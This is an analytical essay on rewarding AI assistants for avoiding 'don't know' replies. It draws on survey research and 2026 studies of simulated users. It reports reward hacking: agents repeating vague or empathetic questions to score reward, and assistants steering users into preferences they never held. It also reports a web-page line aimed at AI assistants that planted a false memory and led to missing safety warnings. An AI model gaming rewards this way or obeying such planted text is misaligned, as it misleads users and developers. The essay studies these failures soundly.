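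### From invented issues to ordinary preferences

Experiments with invented issues show that people will state opinions they did not hold before, and that a small change in a question's form can make this much more or less common. They do not show how many answers to ordinary questions are pseudo-opinions, because that also depends on how many people already had an opinion.

Suppose that 30% of the people without an opinion give one anyway, as in the American studies, and that everyone with an opinion states it. If 20% of the population have no opinion, then 6 out of every 86 answers are pseudo-opinions, or 7%. If 70% have none, then 21 out of every 51 answers are, or 41%. The share without an opinion is 100% by design on an invented issue, but nobody knows what it is for the tone of an essay. The 30% figure also varies, and in the German survey it ranged from 7% to 86%.

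Pseudo-opinions could be more or less common when an assistant asks the questions. They could be more common because clarifying questions mostly use familiar words, and in Germany the more suggestive names drew the most opinions. A student with no preference about an essay's tone can easily say "formal". But the student has read and written essays before, so any attitude that the word "formal" brings to mind is more likely to be about what the assistant is asking.

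Surveys suggest that the problem extends to real issues as well as invented ones. Smith cites a 1978 Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced, and another 8% wrongly believed it was. But he warns against assuming that everyone who lacks the facts has no opinion. A person who opposes minimum wages on principle can reject an increase without knowing the current rate.

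People can also hold opinions that hardly matter to them. *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (Moore, 2011) compares three polls on expanding bicycle lanes in New York City. Two asked people to choose a side, and only 6% to 7% had no opinion. The third asked people who took a side how upset they would be if the city did the opposite. When Moore counted those who would not be upset as having no opinion, they and the undecided made up a majority. Counting them this way may go too far, since people can mildly prefer something without being upset when they don't get it. But the follow-up question is useful to an assistant. If the student says "formal" and would not mind "chatty", the assistant can choose whichever fits the assignment better.

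People who say "don't know" do not always lack an opinion, which also limits the case for accepting that answer. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith describes, interviewers recorded whether each "don't know" came from someone with no opinion or someone torn between the alternatives. About 45% were torn. If an assistant insisted on a one-word answer from such a person, it would miss their reasons for favoring the other alternatives.

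## The view that preferences are formed during the conversation

On the third view, someone who says "don't know" often cares about things that bear on the question but hasn't yet formed a preference. The student may care about clarity, the teacher's approval and not sounding pompous, but may never have considered what these imply for an essay's tone. When the assistant asks about tone, the student has to work out an answer on the spot, and the assistant can help by showing samples or explaining what difference the choice makes. If so, asking whether the assistant elicited the preference or manufactured it leaves out an important case, in which the assistant helped the student form one based on existing concerns.

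This view comes from psychologists who study decisions. In 2026, two groups of AI researchers built simulated users around it.

### Building an answer from basic values

In a 1991 article on measuring people's values, with the question "Is There Anything in There?" in its title, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions. One is that people have articulated values, so they have an answer ready for almost any question and a researcher only has to ask clearly. The other is that people have only basic values, such as wanting to be safe or fair, and must derive each specific answer from them. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

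The main evidence comes from experiments in which people's preferences depend on how the researcher asks. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes one that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

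If the gamblers had ranked the bets beforehand, both methods should have revealed the same ranking. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals in ranking persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and people who ask an assistant for an essay seldom get that much practice.

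A likely explanation is that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win, because both are in money, and then adjust down too little. People who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The same thing happens with more serious questions. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

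In 1998, the consumer researchers James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied the idea to shopping. They argued that people have too little attention to work out complete preferences in advance, so they pick a way of deciding that suits the occasion. People want to choose well, but also to save effort, avoid painful trade-offs and be able to justify the result. A student who has to defend the essay to a teacher may settle on "formal" because it is easier to justify.

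### Answers drawn from whatever comes to mind

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a similar theory of survey answers in 1992. They thought that most people hold several, often conflicting, considerations on an issue and answer from those that come to mind at that moment. The wording of the question and the topics before it influence which considerations come to mind. This would explain the changing answers that Converse found without supposing that people answer at random. In this view, they have real reasons on both sides but have never weighed them against each other.

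Suppose the student has ten considerations about tone, six in favour of "formal" and four in favour of "chatty". Each time someone asks, three of them come to mind at random, and the student goes with the majority. The student will answer "formal" two times out of three, and will give different answers on two separate occasions 44% of the time.

The assistant might first remark that a personal voice keeps readers interested, which is one of the student's four reasons for "chatty". If this reason is then certain to be among the three, "formal" wins only when the other two both support "formal", and its chance of winning falls to 42%. If the assistant instead mentions one of the reasons for "formal", that chance rises to 83%. A single remark can therefore determine which tone is more likely to win, even though the student really holds all of these reasons.

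The research on constructed preferences is awkward support for an assistant that helps people form them. The main evidence that people construct preferences is that their answers change with the method of asking, which makes those preferences look manufactured. The psychologists responded by calling for better methods. Slovic recounts that he and two colleagues wanted survey designers to work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value". The philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a similar lesson for doctors. He argued that if the way a doctor explains the options helps create the patient's preference, the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple rules for doing so.

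### A simulated user with a tree of intents

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DISCOVERLLM* that earlier training methods, including the one by Sun and colleagues, assume a user who has a complete goal and just hasn't stated it. They give the example of a person who wants an essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the person can't say what tone would be better. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The person realises only after seeing these drafts that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

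An assistant for people who form their preferences during the conversation was trained with a simulated user that starts with vague wishes and becomes more specific. The wishes came from existing stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the specific requirements that each work met, made the list more general step by step, and arranged the resulting intents in trees, so that "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". Each work produced an average of between five and six trees, with about 27 intents in total. The simulated user begins with a few of the most general intents and can discover a more specific one only after discovering the one above it.

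Each intent is in one of three states, which determine what the simulated user can say about it.

| State of the intent "includes a cat" | What the simulated user can say about a poem with a dog in it |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered | The animal doesn't feel right, but it's hard to say why |
| Emerging | Perhaps a smaller, more domestic animal |
| Discovered | It should be a cat |

An intent becomes discovered at once if the assistant asks about it directly or shows a draft that satisfies it. Each related option instead adds 0.25 to a score, and the intent advances by one state when the score exceeds a threshold that the program has drawn at random between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, which lowers the remaining threshold to 0.1. If the next reply offers a hamster, it adds 0.25 and the intent becomes emerging. The threshold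 then returns to 0.6, so the assistant has to offer three more related animals, or one cat, before the user can ask for a cat.

The reward for a reply is the number of intents it moves from undiscovered or emerging to discovered, minus a penalty for length. In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token beyond 250, up to a maximum of 1, so a 750-token reply that reveals two intents earns 1.5. Nothing is deducted when the user says "I don't know", so a reply that only asks "What tone do you want?" earns zero if the user can't answer. A short reply with three sample openings earns at least 1 if one of them has the right tone.

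When a reply contains several options, the simulator gives credit for the one that fits best, so offering more options raises the chance of a reward. Only the length penalty discourages the assistant from offering a dozen. A real student may find a dozen openings tiring, or pick the third because they can no longer tell the others apart.

### What the assistant learned

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024 and Qwen3-8B from April 2025. For most versions, they had two larger models reply to the simulated user at each turn and trained the small models on the replies with the higher reward. One version of Qwen also learned from rewards for its own replies.

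They then tested the models in five-turn conversations about works not used in training. The scores below give the percentage of intents that each model helped the simulated user discover, excluding intents that all or none of the models revealed.

| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, with instructions to help users discover what they want | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
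| Llama, articles | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawings | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training helped in most cases, though not with Llama on articles and only slightly with Qwen on drawings. The finished works improved less, and even with the trained models, they met fewer than 40% of the most specific intents.

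The instructions made Llama worse because it responded mainly with clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead and did better. This fits the idea that people need to see things before they know what they want, but it is weak evidence because the researchers had written that idea into the simulator's rules. The trained assistant still did better when other language models played the user, but those tests used the same trees and the same way of discovering intents, so we can learn little from them about whether real people form preferences this way.

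The study with real users is therefore more informative. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with the untrained Qwen, the instructed Qwen or a trained version, without knowing which. They exchanged at least eight messages with it and rated the experience from 1 to 10. Ratings of 8 or higher came from 84% of people using the trained model, 80% using the untrained one and 72% using the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, these are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the untrained one. The trained model's users were also happier earlier in the conversation and spent less time overall.

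Some participants wrote that the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". Others found its options overwhelming or somewhat standardised, and one complained that the model had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

### Questions, examples and explanations

A sample won't help someone who doesn't know what to look for in it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. The hiker can state a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the sole's tread, which affects where it is safe to walk. Asking the hiker about lug depth is useless until somebody explains it.

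Their model of such users, CoPref, adapts a distinction from economics and sorts a product's features by what a person needs to form a preference about them. A person needs only a question for search features, such as price, but needs to see examples for experience features and to get an explanation for credence features, such as the type of fabric. The same feature can be of different types for different people. For the student, length might be a search feature, tone an experience feature and citation style a credence feature.

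Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, including neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say "I don't care", ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

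These figures suggest that "I'm not sure" is often a temporary state, at least with sweaters. But the researchers counted any text in the answer box as a preference. They also did not ask anyone the same question again without giving them new information, so some of these people might have answered a second request anyway. And they treated "I don't care" as a settled preference when people said it straight away, but did not count it as a success when people said it after seeing the examples. Someone who looked at six necklines and learned that any of them would do therefore lowered the success rate.

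### Shopping with someone who doesn't know what matters

To test assistants, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is usually the last thing that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant has five turns to talk to the shopper and can search the catalogue further before recommending five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed by then, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target. On average, a clothes shopper starts with preferences on 4 of the 37 features that apply to the target.

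The researchers tested five models, released between April 2025 and February 2026.

| Model | Released | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 37% | 35% | 11% |

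The best result, 56%, is the highest only among the models tested, and stronger ones have appeared since. The comparison between conditions will stay relevant longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but averaged 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference and 27.7% when some required examples or explanations.

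No model regularly volunteered explanations, and the models often described examples in too little detail to bring up anything new. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue raised its average accuracy from 36% to 46%. That is a large gain for a simple change, but the simulated shopper can form a preference about a feature as soon as a description mentions it, while a person faced with a long list of features for every dress may stop reading.

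In one conversation, GPT-5.2 showed a shopper several dresses and asked about length, sleeves and colour. The shopper wanted a short dress but was open to any sleeve length and "pretty flexible on color". GPT-5.2 noted that sleeves and colour were flexible and proposed to start searching. Saracay and colleagues criticise GPT-5.2 for stopping too early and report that it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns.

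With a real shopper, GPT-5.2's decision could have been right. The simulator is instructed to say "I don't know yet" or "I'm open to anything" whenever it has no formed preference, whether or not its data contains one that could form later. In another conversation, a shopper said it was open to any sleeve style and any neckline. According to the researchers, it had no defined preference about sleeve length but did want a collar, and only a simulator error kept it from saying so. The assistant could not have told from these replies that the shopper had a preference about one and not the other.

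*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* assumes the opposite, since its simulated user says "I don't know" only when there is no preference to find. Training with that simulator gives an assistant reason to move on after such a reply, whereas training with CoPref gives it reason to show examples. Developers can't learn from either simulator how often real people who say they are flexible mean it.

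### Whose preference it is

Neither simulator allows for preferences that form during the conversation, as the example of the shopper who wanted a collar shows. After many questions, GPT-5.2 showed the simulated shopper six black dresses with round, scoop or V-shaped necks or thin straps, but none with a collar. The shopper complained because the dress the real customer had bought had one. A real person might also notice the missing collar, but another might decide that a round neck looks nice after all, especially if five of the six dresses came with praise for their simple necklines.

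CoPref does not model people whose preferences form during the conversation. What the assistant shows determines when a preference appears, but not what it is. Similarly, in DiscoverLLM, a user whose tree contains "cat" will not come to want a dog, however many dogs the assistant shows. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "we model discovery rather than construction". They add that people who begin without any direction may build their wishes entirely from the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result. In both simulators, the assistant elicits preferences that the user was already disposed to hold. Training succeeds at bringing these out, but this cannot show how the assistant would affect someone whose preference was still open.

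A purchase is also an incomplete record of what a person wanted. A customer may have bought the dress for its colour and put up with the collar, but CoShop counts the collar as a preference. Its method for deciding which preferences need an explanation is also crude. If a customer has bought black clothes more than twice as often as black's share of the catalogue would suggest, the simulated shopper can answer a question about colour. If the customer has never bought the target's colour before, the shopper needs an explanation. For books, this means all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can want a particular author.

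Both simulators also assume that a preference never changes once a person has formed it. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal, such as asking for free verse and later for rhyme, in only 4 of their 75 real conversations. This supports the assumption for a single short session. It doesn't show where the preferences came from, because a person who adopted the assistant's first suggestion would also have little reason to abandon it a few minutes later.

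The participants' praise has the same limitation. People would say the assistant "anticipated what I was thinking" if it had found the words for a half-formed wish, but they might also say it if they had liked a suggestion and afterwards felt they had wanted it all along. Satisfaction matters, and a student who is happy with a plain essay may not care where the idea came from. But the developer can't tell from that satisfaction whether the student would have been just as happy to ask for a chatty one.

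The 85% from the sweater study can't settle this either. Suppose an assistant shows two sample openings, one formal and one chatty, to students who had no answer about tone. Half see the formal one first, half see the chatty one first, and 70% of each group prefer the opening they saw first. Every student has stated a preference, so the success rate is 100%. But the order determined the answer for at least 40% of them, since at most 30% would choose the formal opening in either order and at most 30% would choose the chatty one in either order. The sweater study couldn't have detected this effect because it didn't vary which examples people saw.

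Real users have no hidden tree or target item, so a developer who uses these rewards with them faces the same problem as with the PPP reward. A program that counts newly stated preferences would give the same reward to an assistant that showed a wide range of openings and one that showed a single opening and asked whether it was all right.

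## What a penalty on "don't know" rewards the agent for doing

A penalty on "don't know" depends only on how many such replies the agent gets. Avoiding one raises the agent's reward by the same amount whether the student ends up with a better essay, a worse essay or a preference they never had.

### Ways to lower the count

An assistant that wants to know about tone can get fewer "don't know" replies in at least seven ways.

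| What the assistant does | In the essay example | What it means for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clearer question | Asks how the essay should sound when read aloud in class | Helps if "tone" was the obstacle |
| Explains first | Describes how tone affects a reader, then asks | Helps if the student didn't know what was at stake, but takes time to read |
| Asks an easier, less useful question | Asks for the essay's topic, which the request already gave | Wastes the student's time |
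| Offers closed options | "Formal or chatty?" | Helps a student who can recognise the right tone, but leaves out other wishes and indifference |
| Presupposes an answer | "I'll make it formal, all right?" | Suits those who want a formal essay, while others may just go along |
| Presses after a refusal | "But if you had to choose?" | May bring out a preference or produce one |
| Stops asking | Writes a formal essay | Saves time, but fails those who wanted a chatty one |

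Training can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally, and the clearer questions and explanations that designers hope for are harder to produce by chance than questions that presuppose an answer. The assistant can presuppose an answer by adding a few words to a question it was going to ask anyway, but to explain tone well it has to work out what the student doesn't understand. Pressing the student after a refusal raises the reward only if the program scores the student's final reply rather than every reply.

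The number of "don't know" replies is also a poor measure of how much the assistant bothers people. If users can answer everything, the penalty never applies, and Saracay and colleagues point out that an agent's best strategy is then to bombard them with questions. In their tests, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much answerable questions differ from useful ones. They took descriptions of real software bugs, removed some information, and trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about what was missing. A simulated user answered from the full description, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug.

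One part of CLARITI's reward was answerability, the share of questions whose answers appear in the full description. Raising it means lowering the share of questions that the simulated user can't answer. Another part, relevance, gave more credit for questions about the kinds of information that best predicted a successful repair, above all error messages. The other two parts discouraged redundant and generic questions. To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions without answerability or without relevance and tested them on 250 faults.

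| Version | Faults repaired | Answerability score | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 |
| Trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| Trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| Trained with the full reward | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |

The version without the relevance reward asked the most answerable questions, but it helped the agent repair fewer faults than the fully trained version did. The gap is 12 faults out of 250, so some of it may be due to chance. The model before reinforcement learning is a clearer case, because its questions were slightly more answerable than the fully trained version's but hardly helped.

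There is still a case for rewarding answerable questions alongside other things. Without that part of the reward, the agent did barely better than when it asked no questions, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to useless exchanges cluttering the information it had to work with. But an assistant can be very helpful and still often hear "don't know". Even the best version had an answerability score of only 0.373, so most of its questions brought in nothing new.

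Users can most easily answer questions they have already answered. If the user writes in the description that a build fails with exit code 1, a model can ask for the exit code and be sure of a reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore remove overly redundant sets of questions before scoring answerability.

Other rewards for pleasant conversation have similar loopholes. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes an agent trained to interview simulated patients and rewarded partly for empathy. Early in training, it sometimes repeated empathetic statements that conveyed little information. The researchers found this by reading about 50 high-reward conversations a day.

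### The vague question that always got an answer

An agent can even get good answers without learning to ask good questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, where they trained a small model to question simulated customers of a shop. Each customer had a hidden goal, such as exchanging a pair of sneakers. The reward was how much the customer's reply raised the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to the text of this goal.

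In one case, the customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey ones and pay with a gift card. When the model asked whether the customer still wanted the exchange, the average fell from -3.26 to -3.32, for a reward of -0.05. When it asked how the customer wanted to pay, the average rose to -2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which means the probability per token nearly doubled.

Although this reward depends on the customer's real goal, the model could earn it by asking vague questions. The standard simulated customer was cooperative and revealed the next part of its goal when asked questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" In preliminary experiments, the model quickly learned to repeat such questions. This earned high rewards but failed in more complex situations where the model needed to ask for precise details.

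A penalty on "don't know" would not have stopped the agent from asking vague questions, because those questions always got substantive answers. Deng and colleagues solved the problem by training with a stricter version of the customer, who replies to vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked". Many designers would read these replies as signs of disengagement, but here they were useful feedback, because the customer had the information and withheld it when the question was too vague.

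After training with the strict customer, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2. Across five agents, its questions raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. *InfoPO* (2026), which also rewards questions for the information they bring, calls the danger "open-question reward hacking". It describes a check that compares vague openers with requests for a specific item, such as an order number, when both get replies of the same length.

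### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assistant writes an essay for each of 100 students, in either a formal or a chatty tone. Fifty students have a preference and can state it. Another 20 have one but need effort to put it into words. Half of these 70 students want a formal essay, and half want a chatty one. The other 30 have no preference and will be happy with either tone.

If the assistant simply asks what tone they want, 50 students state no opinion. It has to guess for them. The guess is right for 10 of the 20 who have a preference, and any guess will do for the 30 who don't. The assistant could follow one of three other policies:

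- **Policy A** explains what difference tone makes before asking. The 20 now give a true answer, and the 30 still say "don't know".
- **Policy B** suggests "formal". All 100 students reply. The 50 answer truly and 10 of the 20 really do want a formal essay, but the other 10 only echo the suggestion, and so do all 30 without a preference.
- **Policy C** never asks and guesses.

Each "don't know" reply lowers the assistant's reward by 0.1, as in PPP. The assistant also gets a task reward, w, for each student whose essay has a suitable tone.

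| Policy | "Don't know" replies | Penalty | Students served well | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 50 | -5 | 90 | 90w - 5 |
| A: explain first | 30 | -3 | 100 | 100w - 3 |
| B: suggest an answer | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90w |
| C: never ask | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65w |

Under the penalty alone, the policy that serves every student scores lower than two policies that don't. Those two score the same, although one serves 25 more students than the other. Switching from the open question to Policy B raises the reward by 5 but serves no additional students.

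The task reward can correct the ranking if it is large enough. Policy A beats Policy B when 100w - 3 is greater than 90w, so w must exceed 0.3. It beats Policy C when w exceeds about 0.086. In PPP, a solved task is worth 1, which is well above both thresholds, so Policy A would win.

But PPP can check whether the task is solved, while a developer with real students may have to rely on their ratings. Suppose a good rating is worth 1. Of the students who get the right tone, 85% give a good rating, but so do 65% of those who get the wrong tone, perhaps because they never saw the alternative. Policy A earns 85 from ratings and loses 3 to the penalty, for a total of 82. Policy B earns 76.5 from the 90 students it served well and 6.5 from the 10 it didn't, for a total of 83. The penalty did no harm when the task reward was accurate, but here it gives the worse policy the higher total.

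Making the task reward larger or more accurate still won't detect the 30 invented preferences, because those students are happy with either tone and the assistant gets full credit for a formal essay whether they said "formal" or "don't know". An assistant could explain tone as in Policy A and insist in the same message that the student name one, so that the 30 pick a tone and never say "don't know". It would serve all 100 students and incur no penalty, for a reward of 100w, which is 3 more than Policy A earns whatever the value of w. Training will favour this approach unless the insistence itself lowers the reward, for instance because annoyed students give lower ratings.

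### Who loses when the assistant stops asking

Policy C looks worst in the example because the students' wishes are evenly split. If 90% of the 70 students with a preference wanted a formal essay, an assistant that always wrote one would serve 93 of the 100 and fail the 7 who wanted a chatty essay. Policy A would then win only if w were above 0.43.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this problem with a formal model. Each user has yes-or-no wishes about n features of the result and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individual wishes can also deviate at random from the group's. The assistant asks about k features and guesses the rest, and B is the number of wrong guesses. The user's benefit is

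benefit = n - k - B

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

In the simplest case, nobody deviates from their group and 90% of users belong to the larger one. With three features, an assistant that never asks and follows the majority gives 3 points to users in the larger group and 0 to the rest, for an average of 2.7. Asking one question would reveal the user's group, but everyone would then get 2 points, so not asking is better on average. With 30 features, never asking averages 27 points and asking one question averages 29, so asking is better.

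Never asking can therefore be sensible, but an average doesn't show which users are worse off as a result. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. When they gave much more weight to the people who were worst off, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Their model assumes every question is equally tiresome for everyone, which is unlikely to be true of real users. A penalty on "don't know" gives the agent even more reason not to ask, and the people who benefit from being asked often have unusual wishes.

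The score can also count wrong guesses. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as signs of dissatisfaction. Their simulated user has a short list of preferences that settle an ambiguous request, such as which of two footballers called Ronaldo the user means. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment", and the question counts as irrelevant. They tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions with three sets of instructions.

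| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask whenever something is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Refined using all three signs | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

The first three columns give averages per conversation, with irrelevant questions counting for less early on. The model without instructions scored best on irrelevant questions because it rarely asked anything, but it also made the most wrong assumptions. The refined instructions produced the best overall results by letting the model ask a few more irrelevant questions.

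Sun and colleagues use a similar safeguard against agents that don't ask questions when they evaluate their agents. If an agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything, they class the session as high-effort, because the user has to find and correct the mistake. Like counting wrong assumptions, this classification requires knowing the right answer.

### When an invented preference does harm

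The 30 students who said "formal" without meaning it lose nothing as long as the assistant uses the answer only for that essay. The harm starts when it saves "prefers a formal tone" and applies this to other writing, such as a birthday message to a friend, where a student who didn't mind how the essay sounded may care very much about the tone.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how one line saved in a model's memory changes its later answers. Five models advised users on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. All five left out critical information more often when their memory contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The share of answers missing critical information rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected model. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that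 anything was missing.

Cahyono also tested a preference that the user had never expressed. The models summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and then wrote notes about the user. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted every time that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Later, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked something critical. One user with an attached garage wanted to keep a generator out of the rain, and Gemini said to put it "Under an eave or awning" without mentioning carbon monoxide.

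A planted line is a more extreme case than a student who goes along with a suggestion, but the two are similar once saved, because a note looks the same whether the user meant it, echoed it or never said it.

Some designers therefore limit what an assistant may save. The booking agent in *MAESTRO* (2026) is instructed to store wishes that users state freely, but not choices they make from a short list just to proceed, and to store nothing when in doubt. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes rules under which a one-off choice never counts as a lasting preference, and even an explicit preference applies only to the original task. Such rules would keep an assistant from recording a preference when a student picks "formal" from two options. They may not do so when a student says yes to "You prefer a formal tone, don't you?", because this looks like an explicit preference.

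Invented preferences also distort what developers learn about users in general. Under Policy B, the records list 75 of the 100 students as wanting a formal essay: 25 of those who could easily state a preference, all 20 of those who needed effort and all 30 who had none. Only 35 want one. A developer who trusts the records would expect a formal default to fail 25 students, but it would fail 35. The developer would therefore underestimate the value of asking, and a later version of the assistant may suggest "formal" even more often.

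### Why "don't care" is different

A student who says "I don't care" about tone has given a complete answer, so the assistant can choose any tone, but a student who says "I don't know" may still have a preference that the assistant could help them find.

In the worked example, 20 of the 50 students who gave no opinion had a preference. If the assistant can't tell which ones, it has to explain tone to all 50 to help those 20. If the 20 say "don't know" and the other 30 say "don't care", it can explain tone only to the 20. A penalty on both replies would push the assistant to turn "don't care" into "formal", which replaces a true and complete answer with a false one.

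Designers of older dialogue systems, which fill in a form by asking for one item at a time, already make this distinction. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for cinema times and replies "whatever" when the chatbot asks which film. The system treats this as a valid answer and picks a film itself. Otherwise, it would keep asking for clarification and annoy the user.

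A small penalty for every question would account for the student's time without making one answer worth more than the other. One argument for penalizing "don't care" is that the question wasted that time, but the assistant often can't know this before it asks, and answering "formal" takes just as long.

Dutta and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their measure. In their setup, anything missing from the simulated user's list of preferences is something for which any reasonable assumption will do. "Please proceed with your best judgment" is therefore a polite "don't care", and yet it counts against the assistant. They recognised that counting every such question in full would bias models towards making assumptions, so they give each irrelevant question a weight of

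1 ÷ I^(1 - r/P)

where I is the number of sensible interpretations of the request, P is the number of preferences on the user's list and r is how many of them the assistant has already learned or guessed correctly. For a request with nine interpretations and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as one ninth at the start, one third once the assistant has one preference right, and 1 once it has both. This is fairer to an assistant that has little to go on. With a real student there is no list, so the developer can't tell how much the assistant still has to find out.

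"I don't care" can mean that either tone is fine or that the student is tired of the conversation, and only the second is a reason to ask less. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated users, includes a test with separate answers for a user who is indifferent between two options and a user whose preference is not stated. A developer could also sort real replies into separate categories, but a student who says "whatever" may not fit neatly into any of them.

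## Whether removing the no-opinion option recovers real opinions

Penalizing "don't know" leads an assistant to seek answers from people who would otherwise give none. Survey researchers have measured the quality of such answers with split-ballot experiments, in which one random group can choose "don't know" and another can't. The group without the option nearly always gives more answers. Satisficing theory predicts that these extra answers will be about as good as everyone else's, but if they are pseudo-opinions, they should make the group's answers noisier.

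### Experiments in household surveys

Many pollsters leave out the no-opinion option because of a 2002 paper by Krosnick and colleagues, which reported nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. People chose "no opinion" more often when they had less schooling, when the question came later in the survey, when they answered by secret ballot rather than aloud, and when they put little effort into answering.

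The effects of position and effort support satisficing theory, but a lack of opinions would explain the effect of schooling just as well. The effect of the secret ballot is also ambiguous. Someone who marks a slip of paper in private may make less effort because no interviewer is listening, but may also find it easier to admit having no opinion. A student typing to an assistant has similar privacy.

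Krosnick and colleagues then tested the quality of the answers by checking whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether their answers changed when the researchers deliberately changed the question. For example, fewer people should support a public programme if it costs them more, whereas someone who answers without thinking will ignore the price. Leaving out the no-opinion option did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to the change. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

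McClendon and Alwin (1993) had reached a similar conclusion in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*. They used two telephone surveys in the Akron, Ohio, area to test whether a filter (a prior question asking whether the person has an opinion) makes answers more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. The questions came from scales measuring alienation from society, self-esteem and attitudes towards lawyers. McClendon and Alwin found no evidence that filters improved reliability, and for self-esteem the filter may have reduced it.

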